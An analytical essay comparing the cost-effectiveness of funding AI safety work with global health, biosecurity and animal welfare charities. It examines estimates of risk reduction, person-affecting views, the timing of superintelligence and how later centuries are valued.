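| Project | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Relative to GiveWell's bar |
|---|---|---|
| Programme that just meets GiveWell's funding bar | 21 | 1 |
| Portfolio of biosecurity projects | 132 | 6.3 |
| AI misalignment megaproject | 154 | 7.3 |
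| Campaigns for chickens | 719 | 34 |

On these numbers, AI projects score higher than global health projects, about the same as biosecurity projects and clearly lower than projects to help chickens. However, the project team told users to put "very little trust" in the defaults, because its members couldn't agree on them. One reader had noticed that a project to prevent natural disasters scored about as well as the AI projects, even though the chance of extinction from natural disasters is tiny. Much of that project's value came from preventing smaller disasters.

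The defaults also ignore everything after the next thousand years. With a longer horizon, work on existential risk has by far the highest expected value, but the simulated average swings between positive and negative from one run to the next. For example, the small AI template lowers existential risk by between 1 and 55 microdooms, so it can change the outcome in at most about eight of 150,000 simulations. The average then depends on whether the project prevents or causes a catastrophe in those few simulations, and on how large a future is at stake in each. It takes billions of simulations for the average to settle.

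### What one more researcher is worth

Other estimates start from the whole field and work out one person's share. The main model in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* supposes that 100,000 people would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points, with logarithmic returns. One person who joins a field of 350 then averts 49 microdooms. The following formula reproduces that figure:

> total reduction = 20% × ln(people + 1) ÷ ln(100,001)

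The same formula implies that the 350 people already in the field had cut existential risk by about ten percentage points, half of what 100,000 people could achieve. The result depends on this very large claim and on the size of the field. With 2,000 people in the field, the next person to join averts about 9 microdooms.

In the post's other models, the average professional averts 286 microdooms and a new one averts 10. The second estimate is based on the assumption that risk falls at a steady rate, by ten percentage points in total, as the field grows from 350 to 10,000 people. The post concludes that one more professional averts at least one microdoom, equivalent to giving $40 million to GiveWell's charities. The models' agreement is weak support for this conclusion, because each depends on the assumption that a fairly small field can remove about ten points of risk.

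*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gets a much wider range from the same approach. In its low case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point. A year of one person's work then saves about 40 years of life, or one person. In its median case, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of cutting the risk by five points. A year's work then saves a million years of life. (The post describes the cuts as percentages of the final risk but calculates with them as percentage points. If the risk were 10% and the cuts were relative, both results would be ten times smaller.)

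The most detailed estimate comes from *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026). Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between AI safety research and earning money to donate, and tried to keep the assumptions modest.

| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Share of the risk removed when total research doubles | 5% |
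| One person's output over 3.6 working years | 1.7 average researcher-years |
| Output of the whole field | about 15,000 researcher-years |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% |
| People at stake, including future people | 90 billion |
| Cost per life saved through GiveWell | $4,000 |

With these inputs, the career does as much good as $13.6 million of ordinary GiveWell donations. Hazem then discounts the donations by 26%, because powerful AI might soon end poverty anyway or kill the children the donations saved. To match the career, a donor would therefore have to give $18.4 million, or $5.1 million for each working year.

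The rounded inputs give only half the published figure. Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is 0.00016 of a doubling, which works out to about $6.6 million. The gap may arise because the spreadsheet assigns each researcher an average share of the field's achievements, when it should count the effect of adding one more researcher.

A bigger problem is the 0.75% probability of catastrophe, which Hazem had credited to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. A member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. In a May 2026 correction, Hazem couldn't say where the 0.75% had come from. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. If nothing else changes, a 25% risk raises the career's value to about $450 million.

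Most of the 90 billion people at stake haven't been born. With 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance that humanity ends in each generation, the expected number of future births is 165 billion. Hazem halves that to allow for the possibility that humanity recovers from the catastrophe, then adds the people alive now. If only living people count, the $13.6 million falls to about $1.2 million.

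To put these estimates in the baseline's terms, suppose a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, and works for 20 years unless the source gives another figure. The table counts only people alive now and compares each researcher with the $5,000 health charity.

| Estimate | Microdooms averted per researcher | Cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Microdooms*, field of 350 | 49 | $4 million | 500 |
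| *Microdooms*, same model with a field of 2,000 | 9 | $4 million | 90 |
| *Microdooms*, steady returns | 10 | $4 million | 100 |
| *Expected utility gain*, median case | 10 | $1 million | 410 |
| *Expected utility gain*, low case | 0.01 | $4 million | 0.1 |
| Hazem, 0.75% risk | 0.04 | $720,000 | 2 |
| Hazem, 25% risk | 1.3 | $720,000 | 72 |

The margins range from 0.1 to 500, mostly because of disagreement about how much risk the whole field can remove. In the microdooms models, the field can remove ten percentage points or more, but if the total risk is 0.75%, it can remove at most 0.75. An estimate that an AI safety researcher is worth a hundred malaria programmes therefore mostly reflects what the estimator assumed about the field.

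### Differences between programmes

When comparing one safety programme with another, it matters less whether safety work as a whole is worthwhile. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, commissioned models to make such comparisons. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* counts quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability on adversarial robustness, the problem of making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. Research the Center considers ten times as relevant counts ten times as much, and research it considers irrelevant counts for nothing.

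The post introduces the method with a simple example. A $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, and each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years, which gives 1.16 expected research years per student and 11.6 in total. If all ten would otherwise have done irrelevant research, the programme buys 58 expected research years per million dollars.

The full model adjusts for careers, ability, relevance, productivity and the chance of leaving the field. It also treats research done a year later as 20% less valuable. The post doesn't convert research years into reduced risk, so the last column below assumes that paying a talented scientist directly has the baseline's margin of 41.

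| Programme | Research years per $1 million | Margin, if direct funding has 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Summer course in safety for undergraduates | 19 | 4.6 |
| Paying a PhD student for five years | 35 | 8.4 |
| Paying a talented scientist for one year | 170 | 41 |
| Student group at a top university | 140 | 34 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 340 | 82 |

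The stipends score 72 times as high as the Atlas Fellowship, a larger difference than the baseline's margin between AI and global health. Someone who correctly ranks AI first could therefore still lose the whole advantage by choosing the wrong programme. The comparison is unfair to Atlas, though, because it had aims besides safety research and its main organisers were too busy to supply inputs.

Relevance affects these scores the most. By the post's estimate, switching between two plausible views of which research matters can change a programme's result by a factor of a thousand. The discount for later research greatly affects the size of the scores but has much less effect on their order, because most of the students would start research at about the same time. The exception is the student group, which ranks first at very high discount rates because some of its members are already doing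 PhDs.

In companion estimates for professionals, a social event at a machine-learning conference produced 29,000 research years per million dollars. The event cost $5,200, or about $15 per guest, and the model assumes it very slightly changed what guests later work on. Nobody could spend $1 million this way, so a donor with that much to give could not get 29,000 research years from it.

These scores also do not account for harm. If a programme trains someone who then speeds up dangerous AI, that person's research counts as zero, the same as research that has no effect.

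### When safety work does harm

Safety research can do harm. In a reply to Hazem, Dickens argued that much past safety research had sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell. He also worried that work on today's models crowds out longer-term research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, replied that even worthless research is harmful because it takes up attention, and that exaggerated results give people false hope. Warnings may also have backfired. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker who raised the possibility that publicising the danger contributed to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI.

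The effect on the margin depends on how likely the harm is and how large it is compared with the benefit. Suppose a project has a margin of 41 if it is certain to help.

| Chance that the effect is harmful | Harm 30% as large as the benefit | Harm equal to the benefit | Harm three times the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 33 | 25 |
| 30% | 25 | 16 | −8 |
| 50% | 14 | 0 | −41 |

If harms and benefits are the same size, the project does less good than the health charity once the chance of harm reaches about 49%. If harms are three times as large as benefits, that threshold falls to about 24%. Both thresholds would be lower if the project started with a smaller advantage over the charity.

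Hazem proposed a 90% chance that doubling safety research lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8%, so allowing for possible harm lowers the expected benefit by only a fifth. Dickens thought such adjustments mattered less than having an explanation of why past work did harm. He advised people not to start a career in AI safety without such an explanation.

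These calculations use the same value for the future whether the project helps or harms. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would spread quickly through space, their expected value could be massively negative. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of reducing risk and a 10% chance of increasing it by the same amount. If the future is 20 times as valuable in the harmful case, the project's expected harm is more than twice its expected benefit.

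Donors who dislike risk will give the harmful outcomes more weight. The megaproject's score in the 2023 model ranges from 154 to −56 DALYs per $1,000, depending on how risk-averse the user is. The modellers based their moderate level of risk aversion partly on a Twitter poll that offered a choice between saving ten people for certain and gambling on saving 1,000. About a third of the risk-averse respondents would gamble only if the chance of success was above 5%, although the two options have equal expected value at 1%.

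The chance of harm hardly affects the comparison between AI and biosecurity in this model, because the biosecurity template has the same 70–30 split between good and bad effects. It does make AI projects look worse relative to chicken and global health projects, because the default versions of those projects never backfire.

Good evaluation can prevent some of the harm. If 30% of projects each do as much harm as each of the others does good, the average project has 40% of the value it would have if they all helped. Rejecting half of the harmful projects raises the average for the remaining projects to 65%. A donor should therefore be willing to pay a good deal for someone to tell harmful projects from useful ones.

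### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

Nobody publicly scores specific projects in detail across the whole of AI safety. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) asked whether any public estimates compared AI safety charities with each other, and ideally with GiveWell's charities too. Dickens answered that no organisation provides such estimates and that nobody could match GiveWell's rigour. Very rough estimates are possible, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere made some in 2021, but readers would disagree about the inputs, and different inputs would radically change the results. Dickens still thought people should make more of these estimates.

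Dickens had recently compared a test of how AI models treat animals with ordinary animal advocacy. One of the people behind the test told him it cost about $30,000, a tenth of what he had assumed. Cost is usually the easiest input to check, so errors in the other inputs could be much larger.

Claire Zabel, who had moved from GiveWell to Open Philanthropy, added that estimates for AI quickly go out of date. A research method can go out of fashion within a few years, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one party. By contrast, a study that GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. Zabel also thought that few small and medium-sized donors would change their giving because of such estimates.

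Austin Chen of Manifund, a charity-funding platform, also suggested social reasons. AI safety is a small field, and publishing criticism of colleagues takes a thick skin. Large funders gain little by publishing their analyses because they will get their money anyway. Some of the work is therefore private. A Longview adviser said the organization uses cost-effectiveness estimates when advising donors who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. By April 2026, Manifund had published an analysis of YouTubers who cover AI safety and had no others planned.

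Neel Nanda, a safety researcher, thought a single ranking was hopeless but saw some promise in conditional estimates of what a million dollars would achieve if a stated set of assumptions were true. Donors who share those assumptions could then compare projects without first agreeing with everyone else about AI.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* makes the bolder claim that GiveWell would recommend almost nothing but AI safety organisations if it simply wanted to save as many lives as possible. A commenter objected, citing Karnofsky's argument against taking such estimates literally, and added that estimates are much easier to check and correct in global health.

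### Comparing the best with the best

GiveWell's four charities are the few that passed years of evaluation, so comparing them with an average AI project favours global health. 80,000 Hours guesses that careful selection multiplies a health donor's impact by about five. If so, the average health programme would save a life for $25,000, and an average AI project would have a margin of 205 over it, compared with 41 over the best health charities.

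A donor to AI safety can also choose among projects, and may gain more by doing so. If a tenth of the projects do 90% of the good and the average margin is 41, the average is about 370 for that tenth and 4.6 for the rest. A donor who could reliably pick from the top tenth would do far better than the ranking of causes suggests, while always missing it would leave a fairly small lead over malaria nets before allowing for harm. But AI projects have few results to judge them by, and donors will often overestimate the ones that look best.

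The cage-free campaign that freed nearly 12 hens per dollar was also chosen because it succeeded, so donors to animal charities can't expect every campaign to do as well. Dickens told Hazem that someone who cares about the far future should compare AI safety with other ways of improving it, since GiveWell's charities are unlikely to be the best way to do that.

Many donors let fund managers choose projects for them. In its newer model, Rethink Priorities scores whole funds using estimates for the projects they support.

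## Counting only people alive now and the next few generations

Counting only people alive now cuts AI's long-run margin over the health charity from about 50 million to 41. AI still ranks higher, because killing everyone alive would be an enormous harm even if nobody else would ever be born.

People who leave out future generations often hold a person-affecting view. On this view, an outcome is better only if it is better for particular people, so creating a happy life is not a benefit the way extending one is. Some versions count only people who exist today. Others also count anyone who will exist regardless of what we do, so planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer still wrongs the people it kills.

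AI risk can still matter if we count only people alive now and the next few generations. If AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive today, that amounts to 820 million expected deaths. About 62 million people now die from all causes each year, so it would take 13 years to reach that number. Even spread evenly over a century, the expected deaths come to 8.2 million a year, about an eighth of the current total.

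*Ethics of existential risk* makes the same point about theories on which future people do not matter, since an existential catastrophe would still cut short the life of every being that does matter. *Existential risk as common cause* extends the argument to people who care about something other than welfare. Someone who thinks only art makes life worth living should still pay attention to how the world might end, because nobody would be left to enjoy art.

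These arguments give nearly everyone a reason to care about the danger. But they don't show that the next dollar should go to reducing it, because a disaster can threaten many lives and still be very expensive to prevent.

### The break-even cost

Researchers often measure cuts in existential risk in basis points, each a hundredth of a percentage point. In the baseline, one basis point is worth 820,000 expected lives. The health charity would charge $5,000 for each of them:

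> 820,000 × $5,000 = $4.1 billion

AI work is therefore more cost-effective than the health charity if it can reduce risk by one basis point for less than $4.1 billion. The baseline assumption is that $100 million is enough.

The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated that reducing existential or global catastrophic risk costs roughly $125 to $1,250 per present life saved, or about $100 million to $1 billion per basis point of risk reduction. The margin is 40 at the low end of that cost range and 4 at the high end. Lifland nevertheless suggested that ranking existential risk above global health and animal welfare probably requires giving future generations some weight.

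### Gregory Lewis's estimate

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, reached a much less favourable figure. He considered extinction from any cause, not just AI. He assumed that the 7.6 billion people then alive had an average of 32.5 years left, so extinction would mean the loss of 247 billion years of life. He put the chance of extinction at 1% over the century, spread evenly, and assumed that spending $1 billion a year would lower it to 0.99%.

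Lewis's simulation gave a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. He thought this compared well with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare but badly with the best global health programmes. He added that we should be suspicious if reducing existential risk turned out to be the best buy on a view that ignores most of its supposed benefits.

The $9,200 figure probably overstates the cost. Lewis also gives an expected benefit of about 330,000 years of life per $1 billion, or roughly $3,000 per year of life. The two figures can differ because averaging the cost per year gives too much weight to cases where the money achieves little. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to save 100,000 years or a million. The cost per year is then either $10,000 or $1,000, which averages $5,500. But the expected benefit is 550,000 years, so the donor pays about $1,800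 per expected year.

Even $3,000 per year of life comes to almost $100,000 per life, about 800 times the baseline's $122. Both calculations assume that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk it targets, so the gap has almost nothing to do with how hard they assume the problem is. The gap arises because the baseline's $1 billion permanently removes 1% of the whole risk, while Lewis's removes 1% of a single year's risk and has to be spent again the next year. The risk he assumes is also a tenth as large.

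With 8.2 billion people and rounded inputs, the difference looks like this:

| Risk, and how long $1 billion of protection lasts | Cost per life saved | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, protection is permanent (baseline) | $122 | 41 |
| 10% over ten years, protection lasts one year | $1,220 | 4.1 |
| 10% over a century, protection lasts one year | $12,200 | 0.41 |
| 1% over a century, protection lasts one year (Lewis) | $122,000 | 0.04 |

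A donor who cares only about living people should therefore ask how long the benefits of safety work last. A method for making AI systems honest might keep working for decades, or it might fail on the next kind of system. A team that watches for dangerous behaviour has to be paid every year. If the danger is concentrated in a few years, as people who expect transformative AI by 2030 tend to believe, how long the benefits last matters much less.

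The later the catastrophe happens, the fewer of today's people it would kill. At the current death rate, up to 1.9 billion of them will have died of other causes in 30 years, and the survivors will have fewer years left to lose. As Lewis notes, views that count only existing people favour work on near-term dangers.

Counting years of life instead of lives also reduces AI's lead. If a child saved from malaria lives another 60 years and the average victim of a catastrophe loses 32.5, the baseline's margin falls from 41 to about 22, and the break-even cost of a basis point falls to $2.2 billion.

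### What a government should pay

Governments already spend far more than $5,000 to save a life. American agencies start from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That total is called the value of a statistical life, and $7 million is at the low end of the range the US Department of Transportation uses. Its main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

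Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They take their main probabilities from Toby Ord, who put the risk over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. On these figures, the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

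Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money would go to vaccines, protective equipment and a network that looks for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. They assume that the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points and that, when one happens, at least five people in nine die:

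> 0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 expected lives
>
> 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
>
> $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The last line discounts the benefit by 7% a year, as if it all arrived at the end of the decade. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test without counting foreigners or people not yet born. With less cautious inputs, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

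The weakest step is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, for which Shulman and Thornley give no detailed model. They ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. It needs to do so in about 0.6 of every thousand to cover its cost, so the cautious version leaves little room for error.

The package is much harder to justify to a donor, who could give to the health charity instead. Worldwide, it would save about five million expected lives for $400 billion, or $80,000 each. That is far less than the millions a government would pay to save an American life, but it is 16 times the health charity's cost per life. If the package reduced the risk by 0.5 percentage points, its cost per life would fall to $16,000, still more than three times the charity's.

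Those averages mostly reflect pandemics, since AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. At the American government's valuation, that spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. To match the health charity, it would have to save two million lives by lowering the risk by 0.04 percentage points, about 26 times as much. AI spending that lowers the risk by an amount between these two thresholds is good public policy but a worse use of a donor's money than malaria nets.

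The government's test can still matter to a donor who pays for advocacy. If a $1 million campaign led a government to spend an extra $100 million on work that saves a life for every $80,000, the donor would pay $800 per life. But if the campaign had only a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, the expected cost would be $8,000 per life, and the health charity would again save more lives per dollar.

### Disasters that leave survivors

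Leaving out future generations also narrows the gap between AI and some other catastrophic risks. The number of people at stake cancels out of the comparison only if both disasters would kill everyone. Nuclear war probably would not kill everyone, so it looks minor to someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival. Ord gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century.

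| Danger over the next century | Existential risk | Expected deaths among 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 820 million |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | at least 246 million |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 250 million |

The last column assumes that existential catastrophes from AI and pandemics kill everyone, and that a full-scale nuclear war, to which Ord gives a 5% chance, kills five billion people. AI ranks a hundred times higher than nuclear war by existential risk, but only about three times higher by expected deaths. Nuclear work would come first for people alive now if $100 million could cut the nuclear danger by more than three times the percentage it could cut the AI danger.

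The nuclear figure may be too high. Shulman and Thornley themselves put the chance of a full-scale war closer to 3%, and scientists disagree about how much the smoke from burning cities would cool the planet. Counting smaller disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack that killed millions, would also raise the figure for AI somewhat.

### The next few generations

Many people who doubt they owe anything to people living in the year 100,000 still care about their grandchildren. In 2023 Rethink Priorities studied what follows if a donor counts only people who live during the next 120 to 180 years. The 180-year limit is roughly when the great-great-grandchildren of someone now in their early twenties would die.

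With about eight billion people alive throughout, this puts some 1.2 trillion years of life at stake. People alive today have about 330 billion years left in total, if each has 40. Including the next few generations therefore makes preventing extinction three or four times as valuable, a small change compared with the millionfold difference from including the far future.

Rethink Priorities modelled twelve versions of a $100 million project, using the same kinds of inputs as for its AI megaproject. The most cautious version had a 20% chance of having any effect and, if it did, a 55% chance that the effect was good. The table compares four of the twelve versions with projects to help people and animals.

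| Project | Expected basis points removed per $1 billion | Years of healthy life saved per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, most cautious | 0.2 | 13 |
| Malaria nets | – | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low weight for hens | – | 73 |
| Existential risk, plausible | 1.6 | 188 |
| Existential risk, possible but optimistic | 7.2 | 844 |
| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' weight for hens | – | 1,132 |
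| Existential risk, implausible | 72 | 8,525 |

The weight for hens is an estimate of how much good or bad experience a hen can have compared with a person. Rethink Priorities' figures average 0.29 if hens are sentient, while the low version uses 0.01 to 0.04. With the higher weight, the cage-free campaigns score higher than all nine existential risk projects that Rethink Priorities considered at least possible. With the lower weight, seven of those nine projects score higher than the campaigns. A hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp farms scored 1,471 or 18.5, depending on the weight for shrimp.

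Rethink Priorities treated any two projects within a factor of ten of each other as competitive because the estimates were so rough. By that standard, only the most implausible project clearly beat the cage-free campaigns at the higher weight. Existential risk projects clearly beat malaria nets if they removed more than about 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion.

None of the twelve projects was specifically about AI, so AI's rank depends on how many basis points of risk a donor thinks safety work removes. The baseline assumes ten per $1 billion, more than Rethink Priorities considered possible for any project. The study's results imply about 118 years of healthy life per $1,000 for each basis point, so the baseline would score about 1,180, nearly the same as cage-free campaigns at the higher weight. If AI safety already receives $800 million a year, the assumed effect falls to 2.5 basis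 points and the score to about 295. AI safety work would then do 15 times as much good as malaria nets. It would do a quarter as much good as cage-free campaigns at the higher weight, or four times as much at the lower weight.

Attitudes to risk changed the order too. If donors were even slightly averse to their money achieving nothing or doing harm, every project with a 45% chance of backfiring was worse than doing nothing. Projects that were 90% likely to have an effect, and 90% likely to help if they did, could still be better than doing nothing under small to moderate aversion. Donors who mainly want to avoid the worst states of the world, such as extinction, give existential risk work a higher score, but not one clearly above hen welfare work.

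The study favored existential risk projects in some ways by assuming that every project did more good than harm on average, and that a failed project could add only a fraction of the risk that a successful one would remove. It also favored the animal campaigns by assuming that their cost-effectiveness had not fallen much more than 20% to 60% in recent years.

### When delay costs lives

Counting future generations can change which safety projects are worth funding, as well as how much each project is worth. If advanced AI would cure the diseases of old age, slowing its development would mean more deaths from those diseases among people alive today.

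Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what this implies for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when:

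> (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom titles his table of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk", but he later told a critic that they show only where life expectancy breaks even.

People could also wait for safer systems. In his next model, a constant share of the population dies each year before the launch, and safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year. The wait that gives the longest average life is:

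> wait = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately. Waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as the risk falls each year by more than the share of people who die that year.

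| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |

At the baseline's 10% risk, falling by a tenth each year, launching immediately is optimal under the formula. But Bostrom's constant death rate is too high for short waits. He sets it at one in 40 a year to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, which implies 205 million deaths among today's 8.2 billion people in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year. With that lower rate, the formula gives an optimal wait of between four and five years.

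Other assumptions matter just as much. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's answer changes from launching superintelligence now to waiting 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before. It changes back to launching now if life after superintelligence is also twice as good.

In more detailed versions of Bostrom's analysis, safety research goes fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving development to military programmes or less careful countries, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

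A donor choosing between safety research and a campaign to slow AI down could reasonably support or reject the campaign depending on whose lives they count. If superintelligence would end most deaths, a year's delay would mean up to 62 million more deaths among people alive today, so it would have to lower the risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point to be worthwhile. If the donor also counts 10^16 future lives, a reduction of less than a millionth of a percentage point is enough. If superintelligence would not lengthen anyone's life, people alive today would lose no years to the delay, and even a small reduction in risk would justify it whether or not future lives count.

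The prospect of 1,400-year lives makes much less difference to the comparison with malaria nets, because it raises the value of both causes. Preventing a catastrophe would save 1,400 years per person, 35 times the 40 years assumed without superintelligence. But a child saved from malaria today would also have a 90% chance of living that long, so AI's margin over the health charity stays close to a factor of 41.

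### Whether people want that gamble

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out what living people want. He cares about future generations himself, and he doubts the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a step, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

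Readers made similar points in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One said that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, neither of which appears in a count of healthy years. Another argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible view. He added that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch.

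How much living people care about humanity's survival is partly an empirical question. A commenter who defended Bostrom cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the most straightforward way did not find extinction uniquely bad. The commenter also pointed to falling birth rates and how little of politics concerns the distant future. A critic answered that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that almost any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died.

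The critic's example seems the better guide, because it separates the end of humanity from the deaths of people alive now. If most living people would pay something to prevent humanity's end, then counting only what happens in their lifetimes leaves out part of what matters to them. But this approach gives future generations only as much weight as living people choose to give them, which may be modest.

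Differences in values can also undo the effect of safety research. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Suppose a developer will launch as soon as the risk falls to 10%. Research that reaches that level two years sooner brings the launch forward by two years and leaves the risk at 10%. If superintelligence then ended most deaths, the earlier launch could save more than 100 million people alive today, but it would hardly change the chance that humanity has future generations.

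## Giving future generations less weight without ignoring them

AI's margin over the health charity is a factor of about 50 million if 10^16 future people count and 41 if none do. Most of those future people will live only if humanity also survives every danger that follows AI, and the larger figure assumes it will. A donor who doubts this can care about everyone equally and still arrive at a margin between the two.

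In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that the higher the risk of extinction, the weaker the case that reducing it is astronomically valuable, a conclusion that surprises many people who fear extinction. If the risk stays high, humanity probably won't last long, so saving it from one danger adds only a short future.

### Why the level of risk cancels out

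Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is:

> *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 10% a century, the future is worth nine centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

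Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through this century rises by *f* × *r*. Getting through it is worth the century itself plus the expected future after it:

> *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*
>
> gain = *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The level of risk does not change the project's value, because in a more dangerous world the project is more likely to avert a catastrophe but the future it saves is proportionally shorter. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, and removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one century.

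In the baseline, $100 million removes a thousandth of the risk, so *f* is 0.001. Suppose a century is worth 10^12 years of life, which is ten billion people living for a hundred years. (The unit changes here from lives to years of life, because the model values stretches of time.)

> 0.001 × 10^12 = 10^9 years of life
>
> $100 million ÷ 10^9 = $0.10 per year of life

The health charity spends $5,000 to save a child who lives another 60 years, or about $83 per year of life, so AI's margin is about 830. In the same unit, the old long-run margin is 83 million, because each future person in that estimate lives for a century. Thorstad's argument therefore reduces AI's long-run margin by a factor of 100,000.

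AI still has a large lead. It would tie with the health charity only if $100 million removed about a millionth of the risk instead of a thousandth. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* gives the example of a project that cuts the risk by one trillionth, which on these figures is worth one year of life. He is arguing against the claim that even a minute reduction in risk beats ordinary good works. Someone who accepts the baseline's inputs can rank AI first without that claim.

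The risk level *r* cancels out only when the cut is measured as a share of the risk. If $100 million instead cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points, whatever its level, the gain is inversely proportional to *r*. The margin is then 8,300 at a risk of 1% a century, 830 at 10% and about 420 at 20%.

### What the 50 million left out

*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024) identifies three errors that inflate estimates like the long-run baseline. One is confusing the risk in this century with the risk over the whole future. For humanity to have even a 50% chance of lasting a million centuries, the risk must average no more than about 0.00007% a century, roughly 140,000 times lower than 10%. A grant that slightly lowers this century's risk does nothing to make later centuries that safe, yet the baseline counts a share of all million centuries as part of the grant's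 benefit.

Another error is to ignore risks that the project doesn't reduce. If pandemics, war and other dangers raise the total risk from 10% to about 17% per century, the expected future after a successful project shrinks from ten centuries to six, and AI's margin falls from 830 to about 500.

The remaining error concerns population. Large estimates often assume as many people as the available resources could support, but demographers' best models project that the world's population will eventually shrink. The next table shows AI's margin under several assumptions about later centuries, using Thorstad's formulas for growth and a risk of 10% a century throughout.

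| Value of later centuries | Margin over the health charity |
|---|---|
| Halves every century | 150 |
| Stays constant | 830 |
| Grows in proportion to time | 8,300 |
| Grows with the square of time | 160,000 |
| Grows with the cube of time | 4.5 million |

If the population halves every century, the whole future adds up to only two centuries at today's population, and AI's margin can't exceed about 170 even if humanity never faces another extinction risk. But few people would expect such a decline to continue unreversed for thousands of years.

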